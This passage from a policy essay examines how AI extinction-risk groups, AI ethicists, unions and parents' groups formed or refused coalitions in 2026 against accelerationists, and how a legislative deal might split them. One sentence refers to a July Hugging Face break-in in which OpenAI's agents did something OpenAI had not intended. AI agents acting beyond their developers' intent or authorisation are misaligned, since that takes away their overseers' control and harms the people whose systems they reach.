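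Acemoglu could have signed without changing his mind about extinction. The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties before extinction, and the first might be reason enough for an economist who studies automation to sign. None of the signatories Hardin names is a leading AI ethicist. Some may have signed later, but the organisers plainly wanted to show how broad their coalition was, and would presumably have mentioned Gebru or Bender if they could.

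The signatories call for a "prohibition" but don't entirely agree on what that means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it merely required adequate safety measures. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures. A legislator drafting a bill would have to settle which reading was right, who measures scientific consensus, and how much public support is enough.

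Tegmark said at the launch that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that only 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, which is not quite the same thing. More relevantly, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, which is still a large majority. The statement has not produced a prohibition.

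### Children, chatbots and company liability

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes many more demands. Its 33 principles include testing chatbots before release to see whether they make users more suicidal, banning the exploitation of children's emotional attachment to AI, and holding developers legally liable for defective products. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst harms. The declaration also opposes AI monopolies and repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence.

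Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the coalition wrote the declaration at workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it on 4 March. Its members include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen.

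Whittaker, who once called extinction risk a ghost story, endorsed it. So did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found and which is among the organisations most worried about extinction. AI for the People, an ethics group that the MacArthur Foundation funds, is on the same list as Pause AI and Effective Altruism Estonia.

Whittaker need not have changed her mind either. If superintelligence is a fantasy, she gives up nothing by supporting a ban on it, and she gains a large coalition for liability and privacy. Her name does make the idea look more respectable, which is a drawback for somebody who thinks that talk of superintelligence misleads the public, but she evidently thought the coalition was worth it.

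The coalition has also borrowed an argument from the critics. In the preamble, its members attack an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and Gebru and Torres say roughly the same about transhumanists. It is surprising that the Future of Life Institute signed this, since many of the people who first worried about superintelligence were transhumanists.

However, none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias. The coalition includes both trade unions and Bannon, and its members would probably find it harder to agree on racial discrimination than on any other AI harm. Omitting it made a wider alliance possible, but it is the problem for which AI ethics is best known. An ethicist who has spent ten years testing facial recognition could support every principle and still feel excluded by the coalition.

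A letter to Congress two months later covers some of what is missing. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) asks legislators to protect workers from employers' use of AI, and lists discrimination among the dangers. The Future of Life Institute signed after the organisers had delivered the letter. Signing late is a fairly small gesture, but the letter was about employers and not superintelligence, so the signature is some evidence that an extinction-risk group will support a demand made by other groups.

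So far, the "pro-human" campaign has produced more publicity than legislation. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements, starting in five states. On 9 March, it announced that Florida's governor had told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The form could help a parent whose child has become dangerously attached to a chatbot, although it won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

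### Ethicists who refuse

Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, do not want to join such an alliance. In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark and three other researchers. A week later, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked the recording clip by clip in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Hanna also made a sarcastic remark about the phrase "pro-human".

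Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University who used to work at the Center for Democracy and Technology. She said people in Washington were falling for the "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy. Progressives dislike the technology industry and effective altruists are fighting its right wing, so the two groups imagine they are on the same side. She thought effective altruists' funding of election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks made this mistake easier to make.

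All three objected to how the panel described responsibility. Maréchal said that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs decided when to go off, yet the panel spoke of AI taking control and overlooked the people who build it, sell it and connect it to things. The Hugging Face break-in that July weakened the comparison with bombs, because the agents did something OpenAI hadn't intended. But OpenAI had still built the agents and chosen to run them, so the point about human responsibility still applied.

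Bender added that nuclear treaties are promises between governments about their own weapons, while an AI treaty would require governments to make promises about private companies. This makes an AI treaty harder but still possible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private chemical plants, and inspectors visit them.

Bender's more basic objection is the distraction argument, which she repeated that month in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). If she is right that the danger is invented, joining the campaign means helping to spread a false story, and a good liability clause may not justify that. Her position is consistent, but it rules out only campaigns that mention extinction. Maréchal warmly praised an event Sanders had held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, despite a few remarks she thought came from the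 doomers. She could presumably work with the senator on the same companies if he did not involve Tegmark.

### A common opponent

Accelerationists, of whom Andreessen is probably the best known, want AI to advance as fast as possible with very little regulation. According to an article that Currier reposted on his copyright blog, they have almost entirely displaced the people who worked on ethics and safety under President Biden. That is a bit overstated, since the government still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but people in both communities lost jobs, grants and access after January 2025.

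This has pushed their defenders together. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Leicht explains that the 2025 moratorium was so easy to campaign against because nobody who cared about any harm from AI wanted Congress to override state laws without offering anything in return.

Leicht argues in *Failing the Future* that Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political committee, then made matters worse for itself. It wanted politicians to be too afraid to take up AI regulation. By fighting Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, it seems instead to have made the subject more prominent and united its opponents. Leicht adds that people in the extinction-risk community have an interest in exaggerating this effect.

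The accelerationists can also choose whom to attack. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, directs much of his anger at effective altruists. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht suggests that this is because no Republican politicians are effective altruists, so Sacks can insult the group without angering anyone he needs. If he were as rude about parents' fears for their children's mental health, powerful Republicans would object. The extinction-risk community therefore has a strong incentive to campaign on children and jobs, but everyone else has an incentive to keep some distance from it, since allying with effective altruists would make them easier for Sacks to attack.

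Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, rejects the idea that opposing accelerationism makes the extinction-risk and AI ethics communities natural partners. She sees accelerationists and effective altruists as rival camps within the same ideology, the bundle Gebru and Torres describe, and their spending in the 2026 primaries as a proxy war. Her argument is a good reason not to trust an ally with a whole agenda, but it doesn't justify refusing help with a single vote, since the survival of a state law on discrimination doesn't depend on where its defenders' ideas came from.

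### When somebody offers a deal

The fights over the moratorium and Europe's rules for general-purpose models had three things in common. A legislature was considering a specific text with a deadline, an identifiable opponent wanted to weaken the rules, and people could see what was at stake without believing in extinction risk. The less successful campaigns did not meet all three conditions. The weapons campaign meets the last but has few legislators to lobby, and the Statement on Superintelligence was not accompanied by a bill. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

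It is also much easier to block a bill than to write one, because each ally only has to dislike a bill to help block it. Allies writing a bill have to agree on what goes in, and then on what to give up when they are a few votes short.

*A Coalition For The Future* reports that many private conversations at The Curve, a conference on AI, were about a "grand bargain" in which people worried about frontier models would get federal safety rules and accelerationists would get broader preemption of state laws. Such an offer might tempt some of the people who defeated the moratorium to abandon the others.

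The other side faces the same temptation. Suppose Congress offered strict rules on children's chatbots and full liability for their makers, provided that the bill did not restrict superintelligence. Parents' groups and unions might reasonably accept, and the Future of Life Institute would have spent millions of dollars on advertising for a law that left out its main concern. The declaration's signatories haven't ranked their 33 principles, so none of them can know which ones the others would trade away.

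They could reduce the risk by promising one another in advance not to support certain deals. An extinction-risk group might pledge to oppose any bill that overrides state discrimination laws, and a workers' group might pledge to oppose any bill that bars states from regulating frontier models. Such promises would be hard to enforce, but breaking one in public would be embarrassing, and the others would learn something useful if an ally refused to make one. At least one signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, has already said where it might want changes. It endorsed the declaration but noted that the parts on liability and competition would need more work before they became policy.
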